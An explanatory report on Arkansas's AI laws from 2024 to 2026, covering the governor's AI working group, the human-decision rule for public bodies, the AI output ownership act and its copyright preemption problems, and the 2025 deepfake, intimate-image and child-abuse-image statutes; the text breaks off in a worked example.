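# Arkansas's AI laws and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders's opposition to a federal ban on state AI rules

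## The governor's AI working group and the rules for public bodies, 2024 to 2026

Arkansas's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) began in 2024, when Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a Republican, set up a committee to study AI in state government. In 2025 the state passed several AI laws. One sets out who owns what an AI tool produces, and another requires public bodies to adopt rules for their own use of AI. Several more deal with deepfakes, which are images or recordings made or altered by software to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. In June 2025 Sanders led a group of Republican governors in opposing a plan in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

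### Background

Generative AI is software that produces new content. The *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) from the Arkansas Office of State Technology, the state's central computing office, gives text, images, audio and code as examples. To train a generative model, a developer runs a body of data through a program with a very large number of adjustable values, changing them little by little until the output fits the patterns in the data. The trained model can then generate a response to a request that a user types in, called a prompt. Many AI systems do not generate such content. For example, a system that checks insurance claims for signs of fraud also learns from data, but it produces only a score.

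Arkansas's legislature, the General Assembly, has a House of 100 members and a Senate of 35. It holds regular sessions in odd-numbered years and meets in even-numbered years mainly to pass spending bills. A bill must pass both chambers in the same wording before it goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. A simple majority of each chamber can override a veto. The 2025 regular session ended on May 5, according to the Arkansas Senate's *Legislature Officially Adjourns 2025 Regular Session* (2025).

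Some acts contain an emergency clause, which brings them into force at once. An act with neither that clause nor its own effective date takes effect only after voters have had 90 days from the end of the session to petition for a referendum against it. For the 2025 session, the 90th day was Sunday, August 3, and some accounts give that as the day the new laws took effect. The state's attorney general reasoned in *Opinion No. 2025-032* (Griffin, 2025) that nobody can file a petition on a Sunday, so the window stayed open through Monday and the acts took effect on Tuesday, August 5.

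Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law, under the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Two forms of it are relevant to Arkansas. The first is copyright preemption. Section 301 of the US Copyright Act already bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, which is a problem for Act 927, the Arkansas law on who owns AI-generated content and trained models. The second is a ban on state AI laws, which would be new and which Congress would have to pass. The original version of the 2025 proposal, usually called the moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. A moratorium could affect laws on many subjects at once, whereas copyright preemption only affects state laws that resemble copyright.

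### The working group of 2024

Sanders announced the working group on Wednesday, June 26, 2024. Arkansas Business reported the announcement the day before the meeting that formally created the group, which rules out the July 2 date in the legislative tracker MultiState's summary, *Arkansas AI Policy Overview*. The group, formally named the AI & Analytics Center of Excellence, was a subcommittee of the Data and Transparency Panel, the body in charge of the state's data. Robert McGough, the state's chief data officer, chaired the group. According to the Arkansas Governor's Office in *Governor Sanders Launches AI Working Group* (2024), the group would meet monthly for one year and recommend policies for the "ethical, effective, and safe use of AI" in state government. Its first report was due by December 15, 2024.

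The group also had to evaluate two pilot projects, one on unemployment insurance fraud and one on keeping released prisoners from reoffending. An earlier plan, the Arkansas Department of Transformation and Shared Services' *Establishment of the Arkansas AI and Analytics Center of Excellence* (2024), included a third pilot, a data platform for the state's workforce programs. That plan still gave a December 2023 deadline for the first report, so the idea had evidently existed for some time before Sanders acted on it.

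The working group had 20 members. Twelve were state officials, from departments such as Health and Corrections and from the attorney general's office. Four were legislators: Senators Ben Gilmore and Jane English, and Representatives Jimmy Gazaway and Matt Duffield. The other four came from two universities, the state chamber of commerce and an AI training business. No member came from a county, city or school district, the bodies that later had the most trouble with the rules.

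Sanders received the first report on February 7, 2025, as the Arkansas Department of Shared Administrative Services announced in *Governor Sanders Receives Report from Arkansas AI and Analytics Center of Excellence* (2025). One copy has December 6, 2024 on its cover, so the group seems to have finished on time. In its *Initial Report* (2024), the Arkansas AI and Analytics Center of Excellence made six recommendations:

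- have the Data and Transparency Panel set rules for classifying and protecting sensitive data;
- pass laws against the misuse of AI, and work out how to detect AI-driven threats;
- give the panel formal charge of AI and create the post of chief AI officer;
- run AI on secure computing infrastructure that departments share, and update the purchasing rules;
- train state employees;
- build education programs around the AI skills that employers want.

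The group added nine principles, which it called guardrails. Under them, agencies would tell people when AI plays a part in a decision that directly affects them, give understandable reasons for such decisions, assess a system's ethical and legal implications before using it, and keep human oversight of critical decisions.

### What Act 848 requires

Ten weeks later, one of those ideas, human oversight, became state law. Representative Stephen Meeks filed House Bill 1958 on April 1, 2025, with Senator English, a member of the working group, as the Senate sponsor. FastDemocracy's *HB 1958* (2025), a bill tracker's record, lists a House vote of 99–0, a Senate vote of 35–0, and a second House vote of 93–0, required because the Senate had amended the bill. It became Act 848 on April 17 and took effect on August 5 because it had no emergency clause.

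The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1958* (2025) amends an existing section of the state code on computer use and cybersecurity in public bodies, and adds two definitions. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that, for objectives humans have defined, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing a real or virtual environment." This covers chatbots, fraud scores and probably spam filters. The definition of an automated decision tool is much narrower. The tool must use AI and have been developed and marketed, or modified, to make "consequential decisions" or to be a controlling factor in them. The Act does not define a consequential decision, whereas comparable laws elsewhere usually list areas such as housing, jobs, credit and benefits.

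A public entity is any body that taxpayers fund "in whole or in part." The Act lists 24 examples, including state departments, the offices of constitutional officers, political subdivisions (counties and cities), school districts, charter schools and institutions of higher education. A body can fall under the Act without being on the list.

Every public entity has to do four things:

- It must create a policy that defines the authorized use of AI and automated decision tools.
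- That policy must require an authorized employee or designee to make "any final decision" in the course of the job, whatever the software recommends.
- It must develop a training program for all its employees, which has to cover the proper use of AI in deciding an outcome. Counties and cities are exempt from the matching duty on cybersecurity training but not from this one.
- It must have a disciplinary procedure for employees who break the policy.

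Each policy must also contain prohibitions, but this part of the Act is loosely drafted. It lists four banned uses: sending personal political opinions to elected officials, unregistered lobbying, illegal activity and getting around security systems. The sentence introducing the list first calls for prohibitions on the use of both AI and "technology resources," the older term for computers and email accounts, but the clause leading into the four bans mentions only technology resources. Most bodies have applied the bans to AI as well.

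The duty to write a policy has existed since August 5, 2025, but the Act sets no deadline for doing so. It also sets no penalty for a public entity that never writes one, and it makes no agency responsible for checking. The only sanction in the Act is employee discipline. State departments and public universities must hand over their policies on request. That requirement does not extend to counties and cities, although the state's general freedom-of-information law probably covers their policies.

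### An example: ranking applications for help with rent

Suppose a county office runs a rent-assistance fund with 300 applications and money for 100. It buys software that scores the applications and ranks them by need. The software counts as AI because it makes recommendations that influence the real world. It is also an automated decision tool if the vendor built and sold it for choosing recipients and the score largely controls who gets paid. A vendor who calls the ranking "advisory" could dispute that last point, but this would make little difference to the county, whose policy must leave the final decision to a person either way.

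So a clerk must make the final decision, but it is far less clear how much that involves. A clerk who opens the list and approves the top 100 with a single click has arguably made the decision, because the Act does not require anyone to read the files, write down reasons, test the scores for bias, tell applicants that software ranked them or offer an appeal. The applicant in 101st place is worst off, since the software has put that file below the cutoff and perhaps nobody will ever open it. On a stricter reading, turning someone down is also a final decision, so "any final decision" would mean that an employee has to make each rejection too, file by file. I think this is the better reading of the words, but no agency is responsible for enforcing it.

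The Act requires each public entity to adopt a policy forbidding automated decisions, but does not forbid them directly. If a county never adopts a policy, it breaches the Act, but its clerks are not bound by a ban. How widely the ban applies therefore depends on how many public entities have adopted policies.

### The reports and state policies of February 2026

The state's executive branch took its main AI policy from the working group's next report. The group finished the two-part report in September 2025, and Sanders released it on February 13, 2026, according to *Prof. Nitin Agarwal Featured in Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* (2026), a notice from COSMOS, the research center of one of the group's members. The Arkansas Governor's Office quoted her calling the report "a priority list" in *Sanders Receives AI Center of Excellence Effectiveness and Safety Report*.

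In *Government Effectiveness* (2025), the group sought to save money and time with AI assistants for caseworkers and software to spot fraud and errors in Medicaid, unemployment insurance and food assistance. Arkansas has a financial reason to reduce food-assistance errors. From the 2028 fiscal year, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay 5% to 15% of the cost of the benefits, and Arkansas's rate in 2024 was 9.56%.

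The other part, the *Safety, Security, & Trust Report* (2025), lists only the working group and the Office of State Technology as authors. It proposes a chief AI officer, a public inventory of the AI systems in use, AI training for all state employees and a joint cybersecurity program with the Arkansas National Guard. To judge individual systems, the group turned to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Organizations that follow the framework assign responsibility for AI, map where a system could do harm, measure those risks and then manage them. The framework sets no passing score, so its strictness in practice depends on who applies it. The group also justified its proposals by saying that they fit the 2023 White House executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked in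 January 2025, eight months before the date on the report.

Neither part gives results from the two pilot projects. The founding announcement had made evaluating pilots a central part of the group's work, and the first report had said they would launch within nine months. The *Government Effectiveness* report again says that AI "could help" with unemployment fraud.

The safety report had a draft state policy attached, which the Arkansas Office of State Technology finalized almost word for word as its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) on February 24, 2026, eleven days after the report's release. The policy covers executive-branch agencies and their employees, contractors and vendors. Every AI project must go through a risk and impact assessment consistent with the NIST framework. Departments need the office's approval before they acquire or start using an AI system, and they must keep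 testing it for bias and accuracy. They must also ensure that a person does the final review of decisions on matters such as benefits and enforcement. Employees who violate the policy can lose their jobs, and vendors can lose their contracts.

Two days later the office issued the acceptable use policy, which is stricter in places. It covers any system that would "substantially influence" a consequential decision, so a vendor could no longer avoid the rules by describing a ranking as advisory. Systems that materially affect people's rights or benefits need documented review procedures and decision logs. The policy also bans employees from using AI to create photographs, video or voice recordings of an identifiable individual, with no exception for consent.

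To use the rent-assistance software, a state department would need approval, a risk assessment, bias tests and a log, while a county office would need only a sentence in its policy about human decisions. A weakness of the state's stricter rules is that the same office writes them, approves the systems and audits the results.

The state had also begun looking for a chief AI officer before the report became public. The job notice from the Department of Shared Administrative Services listed a salary of $117,734 and closed on January 6, 2026. Heather Saco, the Arkansas Data Office's chief administrator, told Government Technology that the state would take the time it needed to find the right person.

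### Counties, cities, colleges and schools

Counties have been slow to adopt AI policies. *An Analysis of County Government Implementation of Arkansas Act 848 of 2025* (2026), from the University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture's Public Policy Center, examined 20 of the state's 75 counties, chosen at random, and found that only one had adopted a policy as of April 2026. Braden Carr, an intern at the division, checked the ordinances, agendas and minutes of the counties' quorum courts (county legislatures) and wrote to county attorneys, most of whom did not reply. Benton County, the wealthy home of Walmart, adopted a template from the Association of Arkansas Counties in December 2025. Pulaski County, which contains the state capital, had no policy.

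By the usual statistical standard, finding a policy in one of 20 counties is compatible with up to about 16 of the 75 having one, and a search of minutes could have missed a policy that a county's chief executive issued without a vote. Even so, a large majority of counties had no policy eight months after the Act took effect. Carr offered two explanations, that the law was still new and that counties lacked the staff and expertise. One attorney gave an answer that fits both, saying that the county knew about the requirement but had more pressing business, and would adopt the association's template in the near future. Carr also warned that residents might challenge decisions that a county had made using AI without a policy. Because the Act carries no penalty, the risk of such challenges may be the strongest pressure on counties to comply.

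At least one of the 19 has since adopted a policy. In August 2026, Clark County's quorum court unanimously adopted the association's policy without discussion (Phelps, 2026, *Clark County sets policy on AI in workplace*). Employees may use AI to draft non-confidential documents or summarize public information, but not to make decisions on personnel, enforcement or eligibility for services. The rent-assistance clerk would therefore be much more likely to be breaking the rules in Clark County than under the Act alone. Shortly before the vote, the Saline County Sheriff's Office had admitted using AI to tidy the background of a photo from a drug bust. The edited picture showed banknotes with their centers missing.

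The Arkansas Municipal League has also given cities a template and free training. Draft measures from the City of Bryant (2025) and the City of Camden (2025) share most of their wording, and Bryant's still has a blank where the city's name should go. Both drafts wrongly state in a recital that Act 848 "specifically prohibits the use of AI" by public employees. Employees are "strongly encouraged" to attend training under Bryant's draft and "may" attend under Camden's. This could satisfy the Act, which requires a city to develop a training program for all employees but does not say that they must complete it.

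Smaller places were still working on their AI policies in 2026, including Oak Grove, with *A Resolution Adopting the Cybersecurity & Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* (2026), and Tontitown, with a draft resolution (2026) from May. Little Rock has gone further than the Act requires. Under its new policy, which the city announced in *City Adopts New AI Acceptable Use Policy*, a committee approves AI tools before departments use them. The Little Rock Police Department had rules on AI before the Act. Its *General Order 338* (2026), on text tools such as ChatGPT, replaced an order from November 2024.

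Public universities have the staff to write AI rules, and several have done so. The University of Arkansas System's *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Tool* (2025), dated December 4, requires a human to make all final decisions in admissions, hiring and other administration. It does not cover teaching or research. Individual campuses have added their own rules. For example, UA-PTC, a technical college near Little Rock, issued *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in April, and UA Little Rock issued *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in June.

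The Act counts each school district as a public entity, which must create a policy, and the Education Commission of the States describes the law that way in *State Artificial Intelligence AI Guidelines* (2026). But the Act also orders the state's education department to develop AI policies that schools "shall" use. Under the older rules on computer use, the Arkansas Department of Education told districts that they had to use its policy and did not need to write their own. If the department handles AI the same way, most districts' compliance will depend on a single document from the department.

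## Who owns AI-generated content and trained models: the law of April 2025

Unlike Act 848, which covers only public bodies, Act 927 covers anyone who uses a generative AI tool. Sanders signed it on April 21, 2025, and it sets out who owns the results. Moreno (2026), in *States Eye AI Ownership Laws To Fill Federal IP Gaps*, called its rule on generated content "first-of-its-kind." The Act is less than two pages long and leaves much unresolved, including whether federal copyright law allows it.

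### From the first draft to the signed Act

Representative R. Scott Richardson filed *House Bill 1876* in the Arkansas General Assembly on March 20, 2025. Its first version would have made anyone who generated content with an AI tool the owner of both the content and "the model training." If an employer had directed an employee to use the tool for business, the employer would have owned both. The draft made no exception for content that copied someone else's work, for stolen data or for contracts. It also left unclear whether "model training" meant the data, the process or the finished model. On a literal reading, someone who asked a chatbot for a poem could have claimed ownership of the chatbot's training.

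The House amended the bill on April 2 and April 7. The final text, the Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 927* (2025), treats content and models separately and sets conditions for each.

| | As filed, March 20 | As signed, April 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Belongs to the person who uses the tool | Belongs to the person who provides "the input or directive," unless the content infringes existing rights |
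| Trained model | "The model training" belongs to the same person | Belongs to the person who provides the training data or input, if the data was lawfully acquired and that person has not transferred ownership by contract |
| Employees' work | Belongs to an employer who directed the use for business | Belongs to the employer only if the use was within the scope of the job and under the employer's direction and control |

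FastDemocracy's *HB 1876* (2025) lists a House vote of 94–0 on April 8 and a Senate vote of 33–0 on April 15. The Act took effect on August 5, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws.

Neither Richardson nor the Senate sponsor, J. Bryant, seems to have left a public record of why they wanted the law. The bill has no statement of purpose, and the Arkansas House of Representatives' *Daily Summary for Tuesday, April 8* describes eight other bills that passed that day but not this one. Advertisers had an interest in the law. In *Arkansas Legislation Addresses AI-Generated Content Ownership and Publicity Rights*, written for the advertising trade body 4As, Pepper welcomed the bill, saying it would provide "crucial clarity" and make contracts clearer.

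### What the text covers and where it is unclear

Under the Act, the person who writes the prompt owns the content it generates. But the Act has no definitions, and several people can provide input to the same picture. A designer may write the prompt, a client may supply a photo to work from, and the company behind the app may add hidden instructions. The Act has no rule for choosing between them or for sharing ownership. It also treats infringement as all or nothing, so the user may lose ownership of the whole picture if one figure in the background copies a protected cartoon character.

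The person who provides the training data owns the trained model, even if someone else runs the training or pays for the computers. This rule works for a firm that trains a model on its own records. But a newspaper that licenses its archive to an AI developer has also provided data, and on a literal reading it could claim the developer's model unless its contract had given ownership away. A court could avoid that result by relying on the Act's opening words, which concern a person who "uses" an AI tool to conduct training. The user who brings the data would then own the model, and a supplier who only sold the data would have no claim.

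The Act includes an exception for contracts in its rule on trained models but not in its rule on generated content. If an AI company's terms of service claim ownership of everything its users generate, a user could argue from this omission that the Act overrides those terms. The better reading is probably that users can sell or give away what they own, since nothing in the Act forbids it. Even so, a careful company would word its terms as a transfer from the user rather than claim to have owned the output from the start.

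The employer clause gives the employer "the resulting model training data and generated content," but training uses data and produces a model. Taken literally, the clause doesn't cover a model that an employee trains, so the general rule applies and the model belongs to whoever supplied the data. That will usually be the employer, but not if the employee built up the data privately. A court might well treat the wording as a drafting error.

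The other problem is that the employer must have directed the employee to use the tool. The section's heading uses the phrase "work made for hire," a term from federal copyright law. Under that law, an employer owns what employees create within the scope of their jobs, whichever tools they choose. The Act's clause is narrower than this rule, although Pepper thought the bill reinforced it. If a copywriter drafts a slogan with a chatbot on her own initiative, her employer owns any copyright in the slogan, but the Act arguably gives her the generated text. The clause doesn't cover freelancers because they are not employees.

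The Act also gives owners no specific rights or remedies, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes. The firm suggests that courts might instead rely on conversion, the claim against someone who wrongfully takes or uses another's property, or on unjust enrichment, which makes a person give up a benefit gained unfairly at another's expense. The Act creates no register of owners and sets no date on which ownership ends, whereas copyright eventually expires.

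### An example: adapting another company's model

Suppose a trucking company in Little Rock downloads a language model from its developer. The company then trains the model further, or fine-tunes it, on 40,000 of its own repair reports so that mechanics can ask it about faults. Under the Act, the company owns the resulting trained model because it used an AI tool to conduct the training and provided data that it acquired lawfully.

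Yet most of what is in that model came from the developer. Fine-tuning starts from the values set in the developer's original training and often changes them only slightly. Because the developer provided the data for the original model, the same clause makes the developer its owner, and the Act has no rule for a model built on top of another. A sensible court would probably give the trucking company its changes and leave the developer the original. Separating the two is easy if the changes are in an add-on file and much harder if the company altered the original values directly.

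The developer's license would probably matter more than the Act. If the license transfers ownership of adapted versions to the developer, the contract exception applies and the trucking company does not own the adapted model. If the license only bans certain uses, such as resale, the company owns the adapted model under the Act but must still follow the license.

The condition on lawfully acquired data is harder to apply. The trucking company knows where its repair reports came from, but it may not know how the developer got the text used to train the original model. If "training data" includes that text, the trucking company could lose its ownership because the developer used pirated books. If it means only the repair reports, the company could own a model trained largely on pirated text. The condition also covers only how the data was acquired, not how it was used. If the company bought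 repair manuals and trained on them in breach of the publisher's terms, it would arguably still qualify.

### Copyright's human-authorship rule

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy, adapt, and distribute a work, and to perform or display it in public. Copyright protects "original works of authorship" in a fixed form, such as a file or a print. The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights, interprets "author" to mean a human being.

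Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged that rule with a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. His 2018 application named an AI system he had built, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Office refused to register the picture. A federal trial court and then the appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the refusal, as Bomboy (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Judge Patricia Millett wrote for the appeals court that a human being must have authored the work "in the first instance," but that this person could have used AI.

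The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026. The Court can turn down a case without endorsing the decision below, so Bomboy goes too far in presenting this as agreement with the appeals court. The ruling in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* therefore does not bind courts in Arkansas, though they would probably follow it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) could point out that every court to consider the question had required a human author.

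Thaler claimed no human authorship, so his case did not settle how much a person has to contribute. That question is at issue in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in federal court in Colorado. Jason Allen won the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture made with the image generator Midjourney. According to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), Allen contends that he spent more than 100 hours refining prompts, comparing hundreds of versions and editing the results, and that this work makes him the author.

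The U.S. Copyright Office replies that Allen's prompts supplied ideas, while Midjourney determined how the picture expressed them. On this view, choosing a favorite from a set of machine-made images does not make someone its author, no matter how long it takes. The Office would have registered Allen's own edits if he had agreed to disclaim the Midjourney image he edited. It has granted thousands of registrations for works whose creators used AI.

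McBrayer, a law firm that follows the case, expected a ruling by the third quarter of 2026, and on July 7 Romano Law described the case as still undecided. For now, a picture that comes straight from a prompt has no copyright owner in the Copyright Office's view, though Act 927 would give it an owner under state law.

### Does federal copyright law displace the Act?

Owning a thing is different from owning the copyright in it. Someone who buys a painting can hang it or sell it, but cannot stop others from selling posters of it without also owning the copyright. Act 927 makes the user "the owner of the generated content" but does not specify which kind of ownership. If it means only ownership of a particular file, it hardly conflicts with copyright and gives the user little that is new. A right to stop other people from copying the content would be worth much more, but section 301 forbids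 states to create that kind of right.

Federal courts in Arkansas have to follow the Eighth Circuit, the regional appeals court. Under its decision in *National Car Rental System, Inc. v. Computer Associates International, Inc.* (1993), federal law displaces a state right if the work is within the subject matter of copyright and the right is equivalent to one of the exclusive rights that copyright grants. A state right is equivalent if someone can violate it merely by copying, performing, distributing or displaying the work. A claim survives if it requires something more, which lawyers call an extra element.

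In that case, Computer Associates had licensed software to National Car Rental for processing National's own data, and alleged that National had used it to process data for other companies. The Eighth Circuit let the breach-of-contract claim proceed because it rested on a promise about use, which copyright alone would not have created. The court distinguished this from unjust enrichment claims based only on copying, which other courts had dismissed.

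Act 927 fares poorly on the equivalence test because the owner of AI-generated content does not have to show a broken promise, a breach of trust or deception. A suit against a stranger who copied the content would rest on copying alone. Congress worried about state laws of this kind when it wrote section 301. The Eighth Circuit recounts that the House removed a list of state claims that would survive preemption. It did so because the list mentioned misappropriation, the unfair taking of what someone else has produced. The congressman who proposed the removal warned that a state misappropriation law "could be so broad as to render the preemption section meaningless."

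The Act's best defense is therefore that purely AI-made content is outside the subject matter of copyright. Copyright covers works of authorship, and under *Thaler* a picture with no human author is not eligible. Section 301 would then not apply, and Arkansas could protect the picture as it likes. Mayer Brown thinks the Act may survive on this ground, though it calls the outcome uncertain and says a challenge would be unsurprising.

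However, a work can be within copyright's subject matter and still get no protection. The House committee report on the 1976 Copyright Act gives the example of a work that is too minimal or unoriginal to qualify, and explains that states may not protect it either. On this argument, a picture is within that subject matter whether or not a human made it. Arkansas could answer that the committee had weak human works in mind, not works with no author. But copyright protects only what is original to an author, so a work with no author seems to lack originality entirely.

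Even if section 301 does not apply, courts can strike down a state law that undermines a federal one. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that banned using a finished boat hull as a mold for making copies, because federal patent law left unpatented designs free to copy. Arkansas would cite *Goldstein v. California* (1973), in which the Court upheld a state law against record piracy because Congress had left those recordings unregulated. Congress has never decided whether AI output should be free to copy, which helps Arkansas, but *Goldstein* predates section 301.

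Federal copyright law would probably preempt a state-law right to stop strangers from copying AI-generated content. Where a person has added creative work, the result is clearly within copyright's subject matter, so the Act's defense is not available. If Allen wins, the same will be true of many pictures made mainly by prompting, although their makers would then have a federal copyright and need the Act less.

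The rule on trained models has better prospects. Disputes over models tend to involve a broken license, a stolen file or a departing employee who took trade secrets, and each of these has an extra element beyond copying. A state rule on who owns the model could help decide who is entitled to sue. Plain copying of a model its developer published would be a harder case, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers the numbers in a trained model.

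### An example: a copied picture

If a freelance designer in Fayetteville generates a picture of a heron for a brewery's label and does not edit it, she owns the picture under Act 927, provided it infringes nobody's rights. She owns it because she wrote the prompt and has no employer. The brewery owns it only if she transfers ownership.

She now needs a legal claim. Conversion fits poorly, since she still has her file and the rival took only a copy. Unjust enrichment describes her complaint better, but the rival only copied the picture and sold the copies, so the claim looks equivalent to copyright and would probably fail. She cannot rely on federal copyright either if the court shares the Copyright Office's view of prompts. If the rival is in another state, its lawyers will also ask why an Arkansas ownership rule should apply to T-shirts printed elsewhere. Mayer Brown raises the same general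 concern, that rights that vary by state could leave businesses less certain than before.

Under different facts, she could bring one of two claims that existed before 2025, and either would help her more than the Act does. If she had repainted the bird's wings by hand, she could register that part, disclaim the rest and sue if the T-shirts showed the wings she painted. If the rival had been her client and had signed a promise to use the picture only on labels, she could sue for breach of contract.

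### Iowa's bills and the Act's status since 2025

In 2026, Iowa legislators considered two similar bills that avoid several problems in the Arkansas text. The Iowa Legislature's *Senate Study Bill 3013*, which became Senate File 2199, defines its main terms, including artificial intelligence, input, output and user. It gives ownership of a trained model to the person who trains it, so a data supplier has no claim. The data must have been both lawfully acquired and lawfully "used for training purposes." The employer clause refers to the trained model instead of the training data.

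Under the Iowa Legislature's *House File 2691*, the user owns the output unless the AI company's terms of use or a contract provide otherwise. This is clearer than the Arkansas rule on contracts, but it lets an AI company take ownership from its users with a sentence in its terms.

Neither bill passed. Legislative records show that both got slightly further than committee, where Mayer Brown reports they died. FastDemocracy's *SF 2199* (2026) lists a committee report approving the Senate bill on February 4, and FastDemocracy's *HF 2691* (2026) shows the House bill on the calendar from February 23. Both moved to unfinished business on March 19, according to the House bill's record and LegiList's *SF 2199* (2026). The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *State of Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026), a June briefing, confirms that Iowa had passed no law on the subject.

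No court in Arkansas appears to have ruled on Act 927, and in May 2026 Mayer Brown still described a preemption challenge as a future possibility. The General Assembly will have its first ordinary opportunity to add definitions and remedies, or to correct the employer clause, in its next regular session in 2027.

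## Deepfake laws of 2025 and the election bills that failed

In its 2025 session, the General Assembly passed four laws on faked images, intimate images and copied voices, while two bills on election deepfakes died in committee. Sanders signed Act 159 in February and Acts 827, 977 and 981 in April. None has an emergency clause, so by the attorney general's reasoning all four took effect on August 5, 2025. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists July 21 for Act 977, which seems to be a mistake.

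### Act 827: sexual deepfakes

Representative Meeks, the sponsor of Act 848, introduced this bill in February 2025, and the House passed it on April 8, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing criminal and civil penalties for the unlawful creation or distribution*. The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 827* (2025) defines deepfake visual material as a picture or video that looks to an ordinary person like an authentic depiction of an identifiable person. Someone must also have used technology to make it falsely show that person's appearance, voice or conduct. The definition does not cover a fake voice recording with no picture.

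It is a crime to knowingly create or distribute such material if it shows a person nude or in sexual activity without that person's consent. A man who makes a realistic fake nude of a coworker without her consent breaks the law even if he never shows it to anyone. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he meant to harass her or make money. A first offense is a Class A misdemeanor, with up to a year in jail. A later offense is a Class D felony, with up to six years in prison.

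Act 827 may leave a gap by requiring that the fake look authentic. Someone who stamps "AI-generated" across a fake nude could argue that no ordinary viewer would think it was real, even though the victim may be just as humiliated. Another 2025 bill, the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1967* (2025), would originally have required courts to ignore such labels, but Act 827 does not require this.

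The Act also lets victims sue whoever was responsible for creating the fake, as well as the provider or developer of the image generator. A court can award damages, including punitive damages, and order the defendant to stop. A victim who wins recovers attorney's fees.

The attorney general has a separate claim against providers and developers, but only if a prompt-based tool generated all or most of the material and the company lacked "reasonable safeguards," which the Act doesn't define. The victim's claim has no such condition. Taken literally, it would make a company with excellent filters liable if even one user got past them, and the developer of a freely downloadable model liable even if a stranger had removed the filters. A court might read the safeguards condition into both claims, although the legislature included it in only one of two consecutive paragraphs. The safeguards condition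 is the closest that Arkansas's 2025 AI laws come to a safety duty for AI developers.

The Act exempts telecommunications, information and cable services from the criminal offense when someone else provided the content, but the civil section does not repeat that exemption. Forwarding a deepfake is a crime, but victims can sue under the Act only over its creation.

### Act 981: intimate images

House Bill 1967 became Act 981 on April 22, 2025. As filed, it covered both real intimate images and "digitally forged" ones. The House adopted an amendment on April 9, according to Bill Sponsor's *Arkansas House Bill 1967* (2025), and the final text omits forged images. On April 8, the House had passed the bill that became Act 827, so the sponsor probably wanted to avoid two overlapping offenses. A third proposal, on the rights of people shown in intimate forgeries, was referred to committee in March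 and has no recorded action since, according to LegiPlex's *Arkansas House Bill HB1823*.

The older law on intimate images applied only to adults who shared a sexual image of a relative, household member or dating partner to harass or frighten them. The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 981* (2025) makes it a crime to purposely distribute an intimate image of any identifiable person without that person's consent, even if that person took the picture or agreed to it. Unlike Act 827, this law does not punish creating such images and gives victims no new right to sue.

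The penalties are also inconsistent. Sharing a real image to harm someone's reputation is a felony on the first offense, while sharing a fake one for the same purpose is a misdemeanor on the first offense under Act 827. A prosecutor might try to charge a person who shares a fake under Act 981, since that act's definition covers any image that "depicts a person" nude. The defense would answer that the legislature deliberately removed forged images from the bill.

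### Act 977: realistic images of children

Before 2025, Arkansas's law on child sexual abuse material already covered computer-generated images that depicted a child or incorporated a child's image. The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) adds images that are "indistinguishable" from one of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct, meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the image shows an actual child engaged in that conduct. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Prosecutors therefore no longer need to show that the child exists. The bill became Act 977 on April 22, according to Open States' *HB 1877*.

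The Act defines "computer generated" as produced, adapted or modified, in whole or in part, using AI. This covers both pictures generated from a prompt and real photographs altered with an AI tool. The existing penalties apply. Possessing or distributing the material is a Class C felony, punishable by three to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000 for each count (Walsh, 2026, *Miller County prosecutors file 18-count child sexual abuse material case*).

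Police can hold and view the material as part of an investigation. The Act also makes an exception for AI safety testing, because testing whether a model can produce abuse images may produce some. The testing must take place in good faith, in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer. The exemption covers only an "interactive computer service," a term from federal law for businesses that give many users access to a server. That probably includes a company with an online image generator but not an academic who tests a downloaded model alone. A state exemption also does not protect anyone from federal prosecution.

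### Act 159: copies used to sell things

Act 159 amends the Frank Broyles Publicity Rights Protection Act of 2016, which gives people property rights in the commercial use of their identity. No court had recognized such a right in Arkansas before the 2016 law, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Arkansas*.

The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 159* (2025) adds AI-generated images, videos and three-dimensional models to the definitions of "photograph" and "likeness." It defines "voice" as any sound, real or simulated, that listeners can readily identify with a particular person. That probably covers human impressionists as well as voice-cloning software. A business that uses such a copy without permission can be sued for damages and ordered to stop, as the law firm Akin's *Arkansas Protects Individuals Whose Voice or Likeness Are Replicated Through AI* (2025) explains. The business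 cannot be prosecuted under this law.

Existing licenses remain valid, so a contract in which an actor signed away all rights to her voice for a company's advertising may also cover an AI copy. The amended statute exempts service providers that do not know about a violation. It also declares that these rights are not intellectual property for the purposes of Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from most claims over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. The declaration is meant to preserve that protection, so the victim of a fake advertisement can sue the advertiser but will have trouble suing the social network that ran it.

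### An example: one face, three videos

If a man uses an app to put a female state House candidate's face on another woman's body in a video, the law that applies depends on what the video shows and what he does with it.

Act 827 makes it a crime to create a pornographic deepfake video, even if the creator never shares it. The person depicted can sue the creator and the company behind the app used to make it.

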